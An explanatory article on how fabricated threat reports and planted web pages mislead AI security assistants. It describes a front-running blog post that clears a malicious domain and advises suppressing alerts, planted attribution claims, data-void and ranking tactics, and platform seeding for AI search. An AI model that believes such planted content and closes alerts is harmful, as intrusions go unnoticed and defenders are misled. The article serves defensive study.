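# Fake threat research and planted web pages that mislead security assistants

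## How security assistants use the web during an investigation

Security assistants are software systems that use a language model to investigate security alerts or to help analysts do so. Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell one. An assistant usually starts with no knowledge of the particular domain or file it is investigating, so it searches the customer's own records, commercial databases and, in some products, the open web. Anyone can publish on the open web, including attackers. A planted page is web content that someone publishes so that an investigator or an assistant will find it and believe something false.

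### From alert to verdict

Suppose a laptop in a company's accounts department connects to a domain that no machine in the company has contacted before, and the monitoring software raises an alert. The investigation below is a composite, because products order their steps differently.

The assistant first works out what to look up. The agent in ManageEngine's *Using Investigation Agent* begins by extracting the users, IP addresses, domains, hosts and processes from the alert. Some of these are indicators, which are traces such as a domain, IP address or file hash (a short string that serves as a file's fingerprint) that people can look up to judge whether activity is malicious. This step sometimes goes wrong. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a test of language models on threat research, a model mistook a commit ID, the label that a version-control system gives to a change in source code, for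 the hash of a malicious file. Both are long strings of letters and digits, and an analyst who followed up on the commit ID would have wasted their time.

The assistant then checks the company's own records, a step that Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes in some detail. By default, the agent waits five minutes after an alert so that late log entries can arrive. It searches the logs, checks when the company first and last saw the domain, and reconstructs which program on the machine started which other program. If the early evidence clearly points to harmless activity, it ends the investigation. An investigation takes about 60 seconds on average, which leaves an analyst little chance to intervene while it runs.

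If the logs don't settle the question, the assistant turns to the intelligence services that the company pays for. Google's agent checks indicators against Google Threat Intelligence and VirusTotal, a service that runs a file or address through many scanning engines and shows how many flag it. A domain with a long record of flags is easy to judge, but one with none is harder because a clean result proves little. *Indicator of Benignity*, a study that Liu, Sun and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, examined complaints from a security vendor's customers about blocked domains. In 10,266 of them, the customer cited results from VirusTotal or a similar public source as evidence that the domain was harmless. Yet VirusTotal missed a notable number of malicious domains that the vendor's full set of 25 feeds caught, and there is no agreed number of engines that must flag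 a domain before it counts as malicious.

According to Microsoft, its general office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, writes a short query from a few words of the user's request, sends it to Bing and uses the results in its answer. The user can open a panel that shows the exact query and the sources. Copilot can also add internal company information to the query. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for public information about their manager, and Copilot finds the manager's name in company data before sending it to Bing. For a suspicious domain, the natural query is the domain name itself, which is what the vendor in Liu and colleagues' study searches for.

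The search returns whatever pages mention the name, which may include threat reports, forum threads and software makers' help pages. A threat report is a published account of an attack, a piece of malware or an attacker group, usually by a security company or researcher. Threat reports are the most informative of these sources, and *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) surveys systems that extract indicators, attackers' tactics and the structure of whole attacks from them.

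Engineers call the next move grounding: they give the model retrieved documents or search results to base its answer on. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, put it in notation. The system scores each document in a collection for its similarity to the question $q$, keeps the $k$ most similar ones as the context $C$, and produces the answer

$$y = \mathrm{LLM}(q \oplus C)$$

where $\oplus$ means joining the texts end to end. The case for grounding is sound, since a model alone has no access to recent threat information and tends to invent what it lacks. But nothing in the formula measures whether a document is true. Being on topic is what gets a page into $C$. An assistant that searches repeatedly has a further weakness, because a false page that it reads early on can steer what it looks for next.

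Finally, the assistant proposes a verdict. Google's agent labels the alert a true or false positive and gives a confidence level. Dropzone AI, which sells an automated analyst, uses the labels "malicious", "suspicious", "benign" and "inconclusive". The laptop's domain is still unknown, and the question is what it takes for an assistant to label an unknown domain "benign".

### Why the web is worth searching at all

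A false positive is something harmless that a detector has flagged as malicious. Liu and colleagues had access to the false-positive complaints that one vendor received from 2019 to 2024. The vendor's detectors flag about 1.6 million new domains a day for the firewalls of more than 65,000 organisations. Customers filed 123,491 complaints, and the vendor's researchers upheld 121,073. The detectors had not always been wrong in the upheld cases, because many of the domains belonged to small businesses that had cleaned up their websites after attackers broke into them. Still, some of these blocks cost customers money.

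For about 55% of the upheld complaints, the paper reports potential evidence on the internet that the domain was legitimate. It calls such evidence an indicator of benignity, meaning web content that ties a domain to a legitimate application or organisation. The usual remedy, an allowlist of popular websites that the detector ignores, could have covered at most about 38% of the complaints. A web search can therefore correct detector mistakes that simpler methods miss.

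Language models could use help judging whether addresses and domains are malicious. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) tested off-the-shelf models on addresses and domains from 479 web pages of threat reports. They did particularly poorly on domains, and in four sets of results they labelled between 18 and 51 of 52 harmless items malicious. The sample of harmless items is small, but a model that mislabels 51 of 52 is hardly distinguishing them from malicious ones.

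The problem is how reviewers combine evidence. The vendor in Liu and colleagues' study gives its human reviewers short guidelines. A domain stays blocked if there is reliable evidence of malice that still holds. If there is no such evidence, and the customer provides benign evidence or the reviewer finds some on the web, the reviewer unblocks the domain. In all other cases, reviewers use their own judgment. Benign evidence is mainly a description of the domain's legitimate use, and reviewers also consider whether the website describing that use looks trustworthy.

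These rules are reasonable when nearly all complaints come from corporate IT staff, as Liu and colleagues believe theirs do. In the laptop case, though, they could clear an attacker's domain. A domain registered last week may have no record of malice yet, so one page describing a legitimate purpose for it, on a site that looks respectable, would be enough to clear it. Liu and colleagues warn that attackers can forge such pages, and they built a system named IOBHunter to check whether the sources vouching for a domain are themselves trustworthy.

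### Which assistants search the open web

Vendors' documents give a mixed picture, and the answer often depends on settings.

Microsoft's Security Copilot can use the web during an investigation. It fetches information through add-on tools called plug-ins, and Microsoft's overview of them lists one named "Public web" among those that come preinstalled. *Describe Security Copilot plugins*, a Microsoft training unit, explains that website plug-ins use anonymous authentication and need no further configuration. Specialist services such as GreyNoise and CrowdSec require an account and a licence, so the open web is the easiest outside source to connect. Users can switch individual sources on and off, and an organisation's Copilot owners can restrict them.

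It is less clear whether Security Copilot's autonomous agents have the same access. In a document from their public preview, Microsoft describes six agents, including one that triages reported phishing emails and may close the incident itself, and says that the agents "don't support plugins". The plug-in overview, however, describes plug-ins as a way to extend what agents can do. Most likely, the preview agents had no web plug-in while the interactive assistant did, and customers who build agents now would need to check whether theirs can use one.

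Liu and colleagues describe a second clear case, an internal system at a vendor they call only "SV". Three of the five authors work at Palo Alto Networks. When a customer complains about a blocked domain, SV's system automatically collects websites that mention the domain to help the reviewers. SV first got these results from the Bing Search API, a programming interface to Microsoft's search engine. It now uses Gemini Grounding with Google Search, in which Google's Gemini model works from Google's search results, and is evaluating another Google search product. Because this is an internal process that ends with a human reviewer, it doesn't show that any assistant on sale does the same.

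The documents for Palo Alto Networks' assistant list no web search. In the company's *Agentic AI in Cortex XSIAM*, each agent carries out its assigned actions, and customers can connect third-party tools and data through MCP, a standard protocol for linking AI systems to outside services. A customer could presumably connect a search tool this way. The Threat Intel Agent described in the company's *Using XTI with Threat Intel Agent* can read the company's indicator dataset and write to it, including to update an indicator. If an update is based on a false page, the error may outlast the investigation.

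CrowdStrike advertises that its assistant, Charlotte AI, does not draw on the web. In the data sheet *Charlotte AI* (2024), the company claimed that the assistant used only data from CrowdStrike's Falcon platform and presented this as a safeguard against data poisoning. In the 2025 edition, the company promises answers from Falcon data "or user-defined data, not generic or public sources". User-defined data could well include material copied from the web.

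Google's triage agent also belongs with the closed products, since its documented tools are log searches, Google's own intelligence and analysis of programs and commands. Elastic, whose software many companies use to search their logs, offers a connector to the Brave search engine, according to its *Data and context sources connectors*, but the connector is a general feature and isn't evidence that Elastic's security assistant searches the web by default. Infoblox, a network-security company, has described a more open system of its own, Blue Helix, which searches the web, takes in threat reports and adapts its search strategy as it goes.

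An assistant without a search engine still has some exposure to fake threat research. Liu and colleagues' vendor maintains an intelligence collection drawn from thousands of security blogs and technical articles, and Jia and colleagues point out that organisations share threat intelligence widely, so a false report in one feed can spread to many. A licensed feed puts an editor between the attacker and the assistant, but how much that helps depends on the editor.

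### Why a filter for hidden commands misses a lie

The best-known danger of letting a language model read web pages is prompt injection, in which retrieved text gives the model instructions it should not follow. For example, a page about the laptop's domain might contain an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any AI system to close the alert. A content attack misleads the model through false statements alone, such as a claim that the domain is part of an ordinary software product.

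Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, classifies attacks on a model in two ways. An attack can reach the model directly from its user or indirectly through a document it retrieves, and it can work by instructions or by data. Prompt injection through web pages and content attacks are both indirect, but the first uses instructions and the second uses data. In his example, one airline ticket seller tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, and another falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. Either seller could end up with the user's money, though only the first one's text looks like an attack.

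Defences against prompt injection are designed to detect instructions. Developers can, for example, train a model to recognise when a document contains instructions as well as information. Such a filter may work perfectly and still pass a page of false claims, because the page contains only information, which is what the assistant was searching for. Checking the page's style helps little. Schlichtkrull cites evidence that false and true claims generally can't be told apart by their wording, and that people do no better than chance at detecting deceptive intent. Jia and colleagues describe two reasons the problem is worse in security. Information about a new threat is often impossible to check against anything older, and capable attackers can copy the format and vocabulary of genuine threat reports.

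Schlichtkrull argues against making assistants harder to persuade across the board, and he seems right. An assistant that no web page could sway would gain nothing from searching, and it would keep blocking the small businesses in Liu and colleagues' data. He wants agents to check claims against other evidence and consider who is making them, which takes far more work than scanning a page for commands. The line between the two attacks is sometimes unclear. "Analysts can safely ignore this domain" is partly a claim and partly advice, so a strict filter might catch it, but an attacker can leave out the advice.

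### What planted pages claim

Three false claims do most of the damage in an investigation.

- **This is harmless.** The page gives a malicious domain, file or tool an innocent explanation, and the assistant closes the alert while the intruder is still inside. One of the cases in Jia and colleagues' work is a fake blog post that calls a domain benign.
- **This belongs to someone else.** The page assigns an attack or an attacker group to the wrong party. Jia and colleagues tested poisoned documents that tied CozyBear, a Russian hacking group, to China. A defender who accepts such a claim may prepare for the wrong opponent's methods.
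- **This harmless thing is dangerous.** The page accuses a legitimate domain, file or program. Analysts then chase what Jia and colleagues call phantom threats, or block a service that the company needs.

A false accusation can be as hard to correct as a false reassurance. Under the guidelines in Liu and colleagues' study, an article by a reputable security vendor that links a domain to an attack counts as evidence that the domain is malicious. The domain stays blocked, whatever its owner says, as long as reviewers regard that evidence as reliable and current.

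## Fabricated threat reports that clear a domain or blame someone else

An attacker who sets up a new domain knows its name before any investigator does. Jia and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated how an attacker could exploit this, which they call front-running. In their scenario, the attacker prepares a domain for a malware campaign and, before launching it, publishes a blog post declaring the domain benign. When an alert later leads an analyst or assistant to search for the domain, the post is already online and genuine researchers have written nothing about it.

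### A harmless update server

Jia and colleagues invented both the post and the domain, whose name suggests Windows security updates. The supposed author is the chief security officer of a company named ExampleSec. The post's title already clears the domain by stating that it belongs to a content delivery network (a set of servers that companies rent to deliver files quickly) and that a legitimate browser extension contacts it to check for updates.

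The story is well chosen because update checks run in the background and nobody remembers starting one, so the laptop in the accounts department could plausibly have made this connection. Many unrelated companies also share a content delivery network's addresses, so an analyst who traces the address to a big network company learns little about whether the story is true.

The fabricated report copies the layout of vendor research, with a summary, an investigation, an analysis and a list of recommendations. It is persuasive mostly because it follows four conventions of genuine reports.

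The supposed author offers packet evidence, meaning a record of the data that passed between browsers and the domain. They say that every address for the domain leads to Akamai, a large delivery network, and they name the issuer and expiry date of the site's security certificate. The report has only a placeholder for a screenshot from Wireshark, a program that records network traffic. Readers take details like these as proof of work, but they don't prove that anyone captured the traffic.

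The fake report then gives a dated VirusTotal score of 0 out of 98. A real attacker's unused domain would probably have this score, so an assistant that checks it will find it accurate. That makes the false claims next to it look more credible than they should.

The post's author also concedes that several detection platforms flagged the domain, but blames crude rules that react to rare "update" addresses and staff who didn't know the extension was installed. An analyst who reads the post while investigating an alert will find an explanation for it there.

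The report ends with advice to suppress alerts for the domain unless something else odd turns up, and to keep checking for related indicators. It sounds like something a sensible colleague would say.

The post has two weak spots. Several platforms supposedly flagged the domain, yet none of the 98 engines on VirusTotal did, which is possible but odd. The claim about Akamai is also easy to test by looking up which addresses the domain points to. The lookup would contradict the post unless the attacker had rented space on the same network. The pipeline in the demonstration could not do this lookup because it only read documents.

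### Why one post was enough

Jia and colleagues gave the pipeline a collection of about 300 excerpts from vendor reports, news articles and public reference pages, meant to resemble what a company might load into a threat database. Retrieval systems usually search short passages of documents, called chunks. The attacker's post produced four relevant chunks: the conclusion that the domain is a benign update server, the clean VirusTotal score, a statement that the investigators saw no attacker infrastructure, and the advice to suppress alerts.

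Jia and colleagues describe the attack as successful when

$$|C \cap D_m| \ge M$$

Here $C$ is again the retrieved context, $D_m$ is the set of planted documents, and $M$ is the number of planted documents that must reach $C$ before the model bases its answer on them. On a well-covered subject, genuine documents compete for places in $C$, so the attacker may need many planted documents. A search for a domain that nobody has written about is a data void, a query for which almost no pages exist, so a single post can be enough.

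The attacker's post ranked first for the question about the domain, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 is the closest possible match), and the model answered "benign". With the paper's credibility score switched on, a genuine but less relevant document ranked first and the model answered that it didn't know, which was correct given what was in the collection.

In explaining its verdict, the model listed three of the four chunks and wrote that they "collectively indicate" a benign domain, as if three sources had agreed. All three came from one blog post by one author. Splitting a document into chunks makes this mistake easy because the model receives each chunk as a separate item.

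The model's listed reasons did not include the advice to suppress alerts, the one sentence that a filter for hidden commands might have caught. Deleting that sentence would probably have changed nothing, though Jia and colleagues didn't test this.

The demonstration consists of only one domain and one post, and Jia and colleagues call their threat-intelligence cases illustrative rather than statistically meaningful. They report no run with the post removed, so there is no baseline for how the unprotected pipeline treats an unknown domain. The post very likely caused the answer, since all the reasons the model gave come from it. But a full investigation would also cover the company's logs, which might show that the program contacting the "browser extension" server was not a browser.

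*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tests the effect of a single bad document on agents that act on what they read. The researchers planted crafted write-ups in imitations of public security-knowledge collections, and agents retrieved them while working on 11 capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles with a hidden string to find) and 11 real vulnerabilities. The agents used models from three families. The researchers argue that the damage affects what an agent does as well as what it writes. The same risk applies to an assistant that can close an alert or edit a list of indicators.

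### Moving the blame

Jia and colleagues' other case study concerns groups that are already well known. The attacker can't be the first to publish about them, so they try to drown out the existing information. For each of five questions, the researchers wrote ten planted chunks that gave the same wrong answer.

| Group | Question | Genuine answer | Planted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear | Which country is it tied to? | Russia | China |
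| Fancy Bear | What kind of organisation is it? | State-sponsored | An independent firm |
| Lazarus Group | What does it attack? | Finance and cryptocurrency | Education and open-source software |
| Scattered Spider | What is its purpose? | Cybercrime | A corporate red team |
| Scattered Spider | What does the name mean? | A cybercriminal group | A desert spider |

Some of these false claims would do more harm than others. A red team is a group of specialists a company pays to test its systems by attacking them, so a defender who believed the red team claim might treat a real intrusion as an exercise. A bank that believed the claim about Lazarus, a North Korean group, might conclude that it was not a likely target. The desert spider claim seems to offer an attacker no benefit, although it does test whether planted text can make a name mean something else entirely.

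Many planted chunks reached the model. The search on Cozy Bear returned only one genuine article, and the search on Scattered Spider's purpose returned nothing genuine. But ten planted chunks are a lot in a collection of about 300 excerpts, and the web holds far more than that about Cozy Bear. Jia and colleagues also report answers to these questions only from the pipeline with the credibility score, which got four right and declined to answer the fifth. The five questions therefore show how easily planted claims get retrieved, but not that an unprotected assistant would have repeated them.

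Models also confuse attacker groups when the reports they read are genuine. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral 350 real reports, averaging 3,009 words, and asked them to extract facts such as the group responsible and the vulnerabilities it used. Precision, the share of extracted items that were correct, was 0.76, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 in earlier studies that used single sentences or short paragraphs. Mezzi and colleagues blame irrelevant details in real reports, which often mention other groups that have used the same methods. The models were also overconfident, and inconsistent when asked the same thing again.

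Mezzi and colleagues deliberately left attackers out of their study because they considered the problems serious enough without them. Their result is still bad news for anyone trying to catch a planted attribution. An analyst who notices that an assistant has named the wrong group can easily assume it made an ordinary mistake, and may never look for a forged source.

### How well people and software spot fabricated reports

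In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues tested whether professionals could recognise machine-written threat intelligence. They further trained GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, on 1,000 articles from the news site Krebs on Security, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on attacker groups. To make a fake, they gave the model the first sentence of a genuine text and let it write the rest.

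Ten professionals with an average of 15 years' experience then judged 56 texts each, half genuine and half fake. None of them saw both a fake and the genuine text it was based on, and they could not use a search engine.

The professionals accepted 220 of 280 fakes as true (about 79%), slightly more than the 206 of 280 genuine texts they accepted (about 74%). Ranade and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 36.8%, but their counts give 47.5%, a little worse than guessing.

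These figures suggest that the participants had no reliable way to spot fakes, since they judged about three quarters of all the texts, real and fake, to be true. Trusting reports by default is sensible for someone who reads them all day and almost never sees a forged one, but forgers depend on that trust. Because participants could not use search engines, the result applies less directly to ordinary work, where an analyst could look up a suspicious claim. For a newly registered domain, however, a search might only lead back to the fake report.

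The fakes that participants caught contained more language errors. Current models write far more fluently than a small GPT-2, so this clue has probably lost most of its value.

In the fake reports that Ranade and colleagues generated with GPT-2, the model made accidental errors, such as describing APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian and based in Moscow. The reports weren't aimed at anyone, but Jia and colleagues later wrote this kind of false attribution on purpose.

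Ranade and colleagues also fed fake text about the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which attackers tampered with a software company's updates to reach its customers, to software that reads threat reports and stores the facts in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The software recorded "clicks an icon" as one of the attackers' techniques. A query for the techniques used in the breach then returned a single list of four, two genuine and two from the fake. The list didn't include the clumsy sentence behind the "clicks an icon" entry, which might have made a reader suspicious. Ranade and colleagues suggested that an attacker could also insert chosen addresses or program names so that a system would treat them as benign. They left that for future work, and the Texas demonstration comes close to doing it.

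Later work by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected*, had similar results. They also trained a language model on security texts, then had crowdsourced annotators judge its output. The annotators couldn't tell the generated texts from genuine ones, and a background in computer science didn't help. The researchers tested several automatic misinformation detectors on the texts to set baseline scores for later research, and they published the data because no public dataset of fake threat intelligence existed. Jia and colleagues conclude from the study that detection needs several steps rather than one classifier. Researchers also don't need a large model to produce such texts. *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?* (Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec, 2025) evaluated synthetic threat intelligence from TinyLlama, a model small enough to run on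 an ordinary computer.

*False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) reports that a specialised classifier accepted 97% of adversarial texts as security news when they were not. The rate was 75% for GPT-4o and 68% for GPT-5-mini. These rates do not measure how often the models believed fake threat reports. In one example, a notice about a software upgrade includes a number in the format of a vulnerability record and uses "RCE", the usual abbreviation for remote code execution, to mean "Remote Configuration Expansion". The classifiers accepted such texts because of their vocabulary.

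The researchers reached these rates after revising the instructions for generating the texts over five rounds. Before the revisions, the rates were 87% for the specialised classifier and 51% for each of the OpenAI models. After the revisions, three analysts removed 1,340 of the 11,074 texts because they didn't look enough like security news. A less patient attacker, or one without a copy of the classifier to practise on, would probably do worse. Texts of 256 to 1,000 characters got through at about the same rates as tweets.

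The numbers matter most for flooding, in which an attacker sends so much plausible junk into a threat feed that analysts miss the real warnings. They matter less for a post that clears a domain, because it is already about security and would pass this kind of filter without any trickery.

Shafee and colleagues also examined what happens when a company retrains its classifier on fake texts that the system has wrongly accepted. They added 9,402 fakes in seven rounds. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of genuine items it finds and has a maximum of 1, was still about 0.90 after 4,500 fakes. By the end it had dropped to 0.57, and the classifier was missing about half of the genuine security texts. The attack therefore works only if the attacker keeps it up through many rounds of retraining, which takes far more effort than publishing a post that answers one question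 about one domain.

### A fake research blog in January 2021

Attackers have run a convincing security research outlet. Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers, described it in *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) and attributed the campaign to a government-backed entity in North Korea. The operators set up a research blog and several Twitter accounts, which they used to link to the blog, publish videos of claimed exploits and repost one another.

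The blog analyzed vulnerabilities that others had already disclosed, so readers could confirm that they existed. It also published "guest" posts from legitimate researchers who didn't know who was running it. Weidemann thinks the operators probably did this to build credibility.

At least one of the operators' own claims was false. On 14 January 2021 they shared a video of what they presented as a working exploit for a recently patched flaw in Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Several YouTube commenters said the video was fake. The operators then used another of their Twitter accounts to repost it and insist that it was "not a fake video". Weidemann's group carefully reviewed the video and agreed with the commenters that it was fake.

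After contacting a researcher, the operators proposed working together and sent a project file containing malware. Other researchers only followed a link to an article on the blog, and malware was soon running on their computers. Their Windows and Chrome installations were up to date, and Google could not explain at the time how the infection worked. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the owner of the security research firm Hyperion Gray was among the victims. According to Help Net Security's *Security researchers targeted by North Korean hackers* (2021), Microsoft also attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a North Korean state-sponsored group. Microsoft had noticed the campaign when its security software detected an attack in progress.

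According to Google's account, the operators used the articles as bait to get malware onto researchers' computers. That account doesn't support Ranade and colleagues, who cite the campaign as an attempt to divert researchers from credible sources of threat intelligence. As far as Weidemann describes, the operators never used the blog to declare one of their own domains safe.

Even so, the campaign shows that a state-backed group will do the work needed to plant a convincing report. It built a blog over time, filled it with accurate material, borrowed other people's reputations and defended a false claim when challenged. Security researchers, who should be among the hardest readers to fool, trusted it enough to click links and collaborate. A group with such a blog could add one false post about a domain with almost no extra work, and the accurate articles around it would help the post pass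 a check of whether the site looks trustworthy.

### The record of real cases

None of these studies documents a confirmed case of a planted fake threat report leading a security assistant to a wrong verdict. The Texas post was used only in the laboratory, and Ranade and colleagues kept their fakes on their own machines. Shafee and colleagues write that confirmed poisoning of threat-intelligence platforms is rarely made public. News coverage and companies' incident reports may describe cases missing from the research literature.

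The closest thing they describe is a steady supply of false breach claims. Criminals and scammers on web forums announce that they have hacked a large company, or offer "fresh" stolen data that is invented or recycled from an old leak. Journalists repeat the claims, or the claims enter the threat feeds that security tools read before anyone has checked them, and defenders waste time on them. But these claims make a harmless situation look dangerous, which is the opposite of what an intruder wants, and the people making them were presumably after buyers and attention rather than trying to influence an assistant's verdict.

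The gap in the record is hard to interpret. If a planted post led an assistant to close an alert, the company would have little reason to reopen it. Someone would have to discover the intrusion by other means, return to the original investigation and notice that one of the cited pages was forged. By then the attacker might have taken the page down. A company that worked this out would have little incentive to publish what happened.

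On the other hand, attackers may not need the method yet. Publishing a post about a domain before using it draws unwanted attention to the domain, and a threat researcher who found the post might wonder why a security company had investigated a domain with no visitors. Many intruders can avoid this risk by using a domain that raises no alert.

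## How planted pages reach the assistant's search results

A fake post doesn't help an attacker until an assistant's search returns it. A search engine has to find and index the page, the assistant has to write a query that matches it, and the page has to rank high enough for the model to read it. Each of these steps is an obstacle for a post about a famous hacking group, but most are easy when the post is about a domain that nobody has mentioned before.

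### Getting into the index

Search engines discover pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and download text. The engines store that text in an index and search the index instead of the live web. A new site with no links pointing to it may stay out of the index for a long time.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) varied how easily search engines could find planted pages. The researchers created content for 56 data voids. They put the content for 20 on a domain that was more than six years old and already had links from other sites, and new pages there entered the index within two days. They put the content for another 21 on brand-new sites and asked Google to index them. The content for the remaining 15 went on new sites that search engines had to find unaided. This last group was the smallest because the researchers expected low visibility to make the attack fail.

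In Jia and colleagues' front-running scenario, the attacker chooses when the campaign begins, so a delay of a few days or weeks matters very little to them.

### The query the assistant writes

An assistant rarely passes the user's question to the search engine unchanged. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues recorded the searches that ChatGPT's website ran for up to 80 questions, most of them asked 20 times. The two newest quick-answer settings never reused the user's exact wording. A slower setting that reasons at length ran about 12 queries per answer, and its queries became more specific as it went. The share limited to a particular website rose from 25% in the first round of searching to 55% in later rounds, and the share containing a phrase in quotation marks rose from 1% to 23%.

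A search limited to a vendor's website will miss a planted page on another site. A search for a domain name in quotation marks should return only pages that contain the name, so if the attacker wrote the only such page, the assistant will get the attacker's page.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet service to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini and logged their searches. ChatGPT split a question into about four short queries, kept 43% of the question's words and added the current year to about a quarter of the queries. Queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%. Gemini wrote about three sub-questions that stayed closer to the original.

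An attacker can't predict the exact query, but doesn't need to when the question is about a domain, because almost any sensible query will contain the domain's name.

Neither study tested a security assistant. The Gemini results come closest, because the vendor that Liu and colleagues studied also uses Gemini with Google Search to look up domains. However, Chen and Koudas tested a small, cheap version of Gemini.

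### Ranking, and the cut at k

To compare a query with a document by meaning, a retrieval system turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar lists. Jia and colleagues write the selection of the $k$ most similar documents as

$$C = \underset{d \in D}{\operatorname{top-}k}\ \mathrm{sim}(q,d), \qquad \mathrm{sim}(q,d) = \frac{\phi(q)\cdot\phi(d)}{\lVert\phi(q)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(d)\rVert}$$

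where $D$ is the collection, $\phi$ is the function that produces the embeddings, and the fraction is the cosine similarity from the previous section.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the first number reflects how closely a text relates to the laptop's domain or similar ones, and the second reflects how much it concerns security in general. The query "is this domain malicious?" has the embedding (4, 3), and the collection holds four documents.

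| Document | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Planted post calling the domain harmless | (12, 5) | 63/65 ≈ 0.97 |
| Genuine report on a different suspicious domain | (5, 12) | 56/65 ≈ 0.86 |
| Guide to investigating unknown domains | (7, 24) | 100/125 = 0.80 |
| Article about choosing passwords | (0, 1) | 3/5 = 0.60 |

With $k = 2$, the model receives the planted post and a report about some other domain. Only the post is relevant to the question. Without the post, the model would receive the report and the guide, neither of which mentions the domain in question, and it should answer that it doesn't know.

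Some systems also discard documents below a minimum similarity, which can remove genuine documents and keep the planted one. In the example, a minimum of 0.9 would leave only the planted post in the context. In Jia and colleagues' demonstration, a minimum of 0.75 would have kept the fake post (0.84) and dropped the genuine document (0.68) that their credibility score put in its place.

Commercial systems are more complicated. Some match pages to a query by both meaning and exact words, which helps when the query is an odd string of characters such as a domain name. The search tool in *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a test environment for AI agents, does both. It shows the agent ten results, each with a title, a short extract and the site name, and the agent must open a result to see the full article. In such a system, a planted page needs a title and extract that make it look worth opening.

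In Chen and Koudas' data, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first, but 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. All of the 22,315 pages it cited had come up in its searches. Part of the advantage of ranking first came from the order in which the model read the sources. When the researchers showed the model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

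An analyst can't reliably check the assistant's work by repeating the search in a browser. About 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved and 93% of the pages Gemini cited were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, even though Gemini was using Google Search. The analyst also sees only the cited pages, but the other two dozen retrieved pages may have influenced the answer too.

### When the search finds nothing

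Liu and colleagues measured how often a web search for a flagged domain returns no usable results. Their vendor's detectors and outside feeds flagged about 15.1 million registered domains as malicious between 1 March and 1 May 2025. The researchers set aside those that matched patterns from known attack campaigns, because these were unlikely to be false positives, and searched the web for the remaining 1,065,587. Usable results came back for 16,033 domains, about 1.5%, and Google returned nothing for most of the others.

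The attacker's share of the web evidence about a domain is

$$s = \frac{m}{m+g}$$

where $m$ is the number of planted pages about the domain that the search returns and $g$ is the number of genuine ones. For 1,049,554 of the domains, $g$ was zero as far as the search could tell. One planted page would have given the attacker $s = 1$, or all of the web evidence. If one genuine page existed, a single planted page would give the attacker half, and two would give them two thirds.

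Even if planted pages make up all the web evidence about a domain, the assistant may also have the company's logs and paid intelligence. At least one detector had also already flagged each domain in this sample as malicious. Even less has probably been written about a domain that an attacker is still saving for a campaign, and there may be no detection to contradict the planted page.

The 1.5% is far below the 55% of upheld customer complaints for which the same study reports potential evidence of legitimacy on the web. But people complain about domains they use, such as a supplier's website, and those domains are more likely to have a presence online. A reviewer who spends all day on complaints could reasonably come to expect that a harmless domain will have a page supporting its legitimacy and a malicious one won't. An attacker can exploit that expectation by publishing one post that makes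 a malicious domain look legitimate.

Planted pages face more competition when the question is about a well-known group such as Lazarus, from North Korea. If the assistant keeps ten passages and the web has far more than ten good ones, a single planted page would supply at most one of the ten, and the attacker would need six for a majority. Each planted page would also have to outrank established sources. In Jia and colleagues' tests on famous groups, the most credible genuine documents came from Wikipedia, CrowdStrike and the security news site Cyware.

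When a subject is well known, the model's existing knowledge also affects the search and the answer. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT put a brand into its search queries in 67% of cases when it already associated the brand with the question, and in 11% otherwise. It also favored familiar websites. Chen and Koudas then repeated the study with small software vendors that ChatGPT's model barely knew. When ChatGPT cited an independent page that named one of these vendors, the odds that its answer also named the vendor were roughly 40 times higher. For big internet providers, the odds were about four times higher. These are associations in commercial questions, but an unknown domain probably behaves more like a small vendor than a big brand.

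### Borrowing a reputation

An attacker who doesn't want to wait for a new site to build a reputation with search engines can publish on a site that already has one. Criminals who manipulate search rankings to spread malware do the same. The attacker can use a long-established domain, as in the data-void experiment, or a large platform that lets anyone post. Forum comments can also reach search results this way.

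*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) tested large platforms with ten invented subjects. For each subject, the researchers published a post on the Chinese web portal Sohu, on YouTube and on the Chinese software developer site CSDN. These three channels had worked best in an earlier round, so the results show what a well-prepared attacker might achieve. The researchers then asked ten AI search services three questions about each subject every day for a week, which gave 210 answers per subject.

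An invented snack shop was cited in 51% of answers, a television show in 30% and a smart-home device in 22%. One subject failed, apparently because the services misread or rewrote its name. A planted page about an oddly spelled domain could fail the same way if the assistant "corrects" the name before searching.

A page added to a compromised website similarly benefits from the site's age and links. Many such sites are available to attackers. In the same two months of 2025, Liu and colleagues identified 2,051 flagged domains that had legitimate owners but confirmed malicious activity.

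They also describe a problem they call residual trust, which requires no planted page. When a legitimate domain expires, anyone can register it, and the old pages describing its former owner stay online. An attacker who buys the domain inherits those descriptions, all of which were true when written.

### Writing pages for AI search

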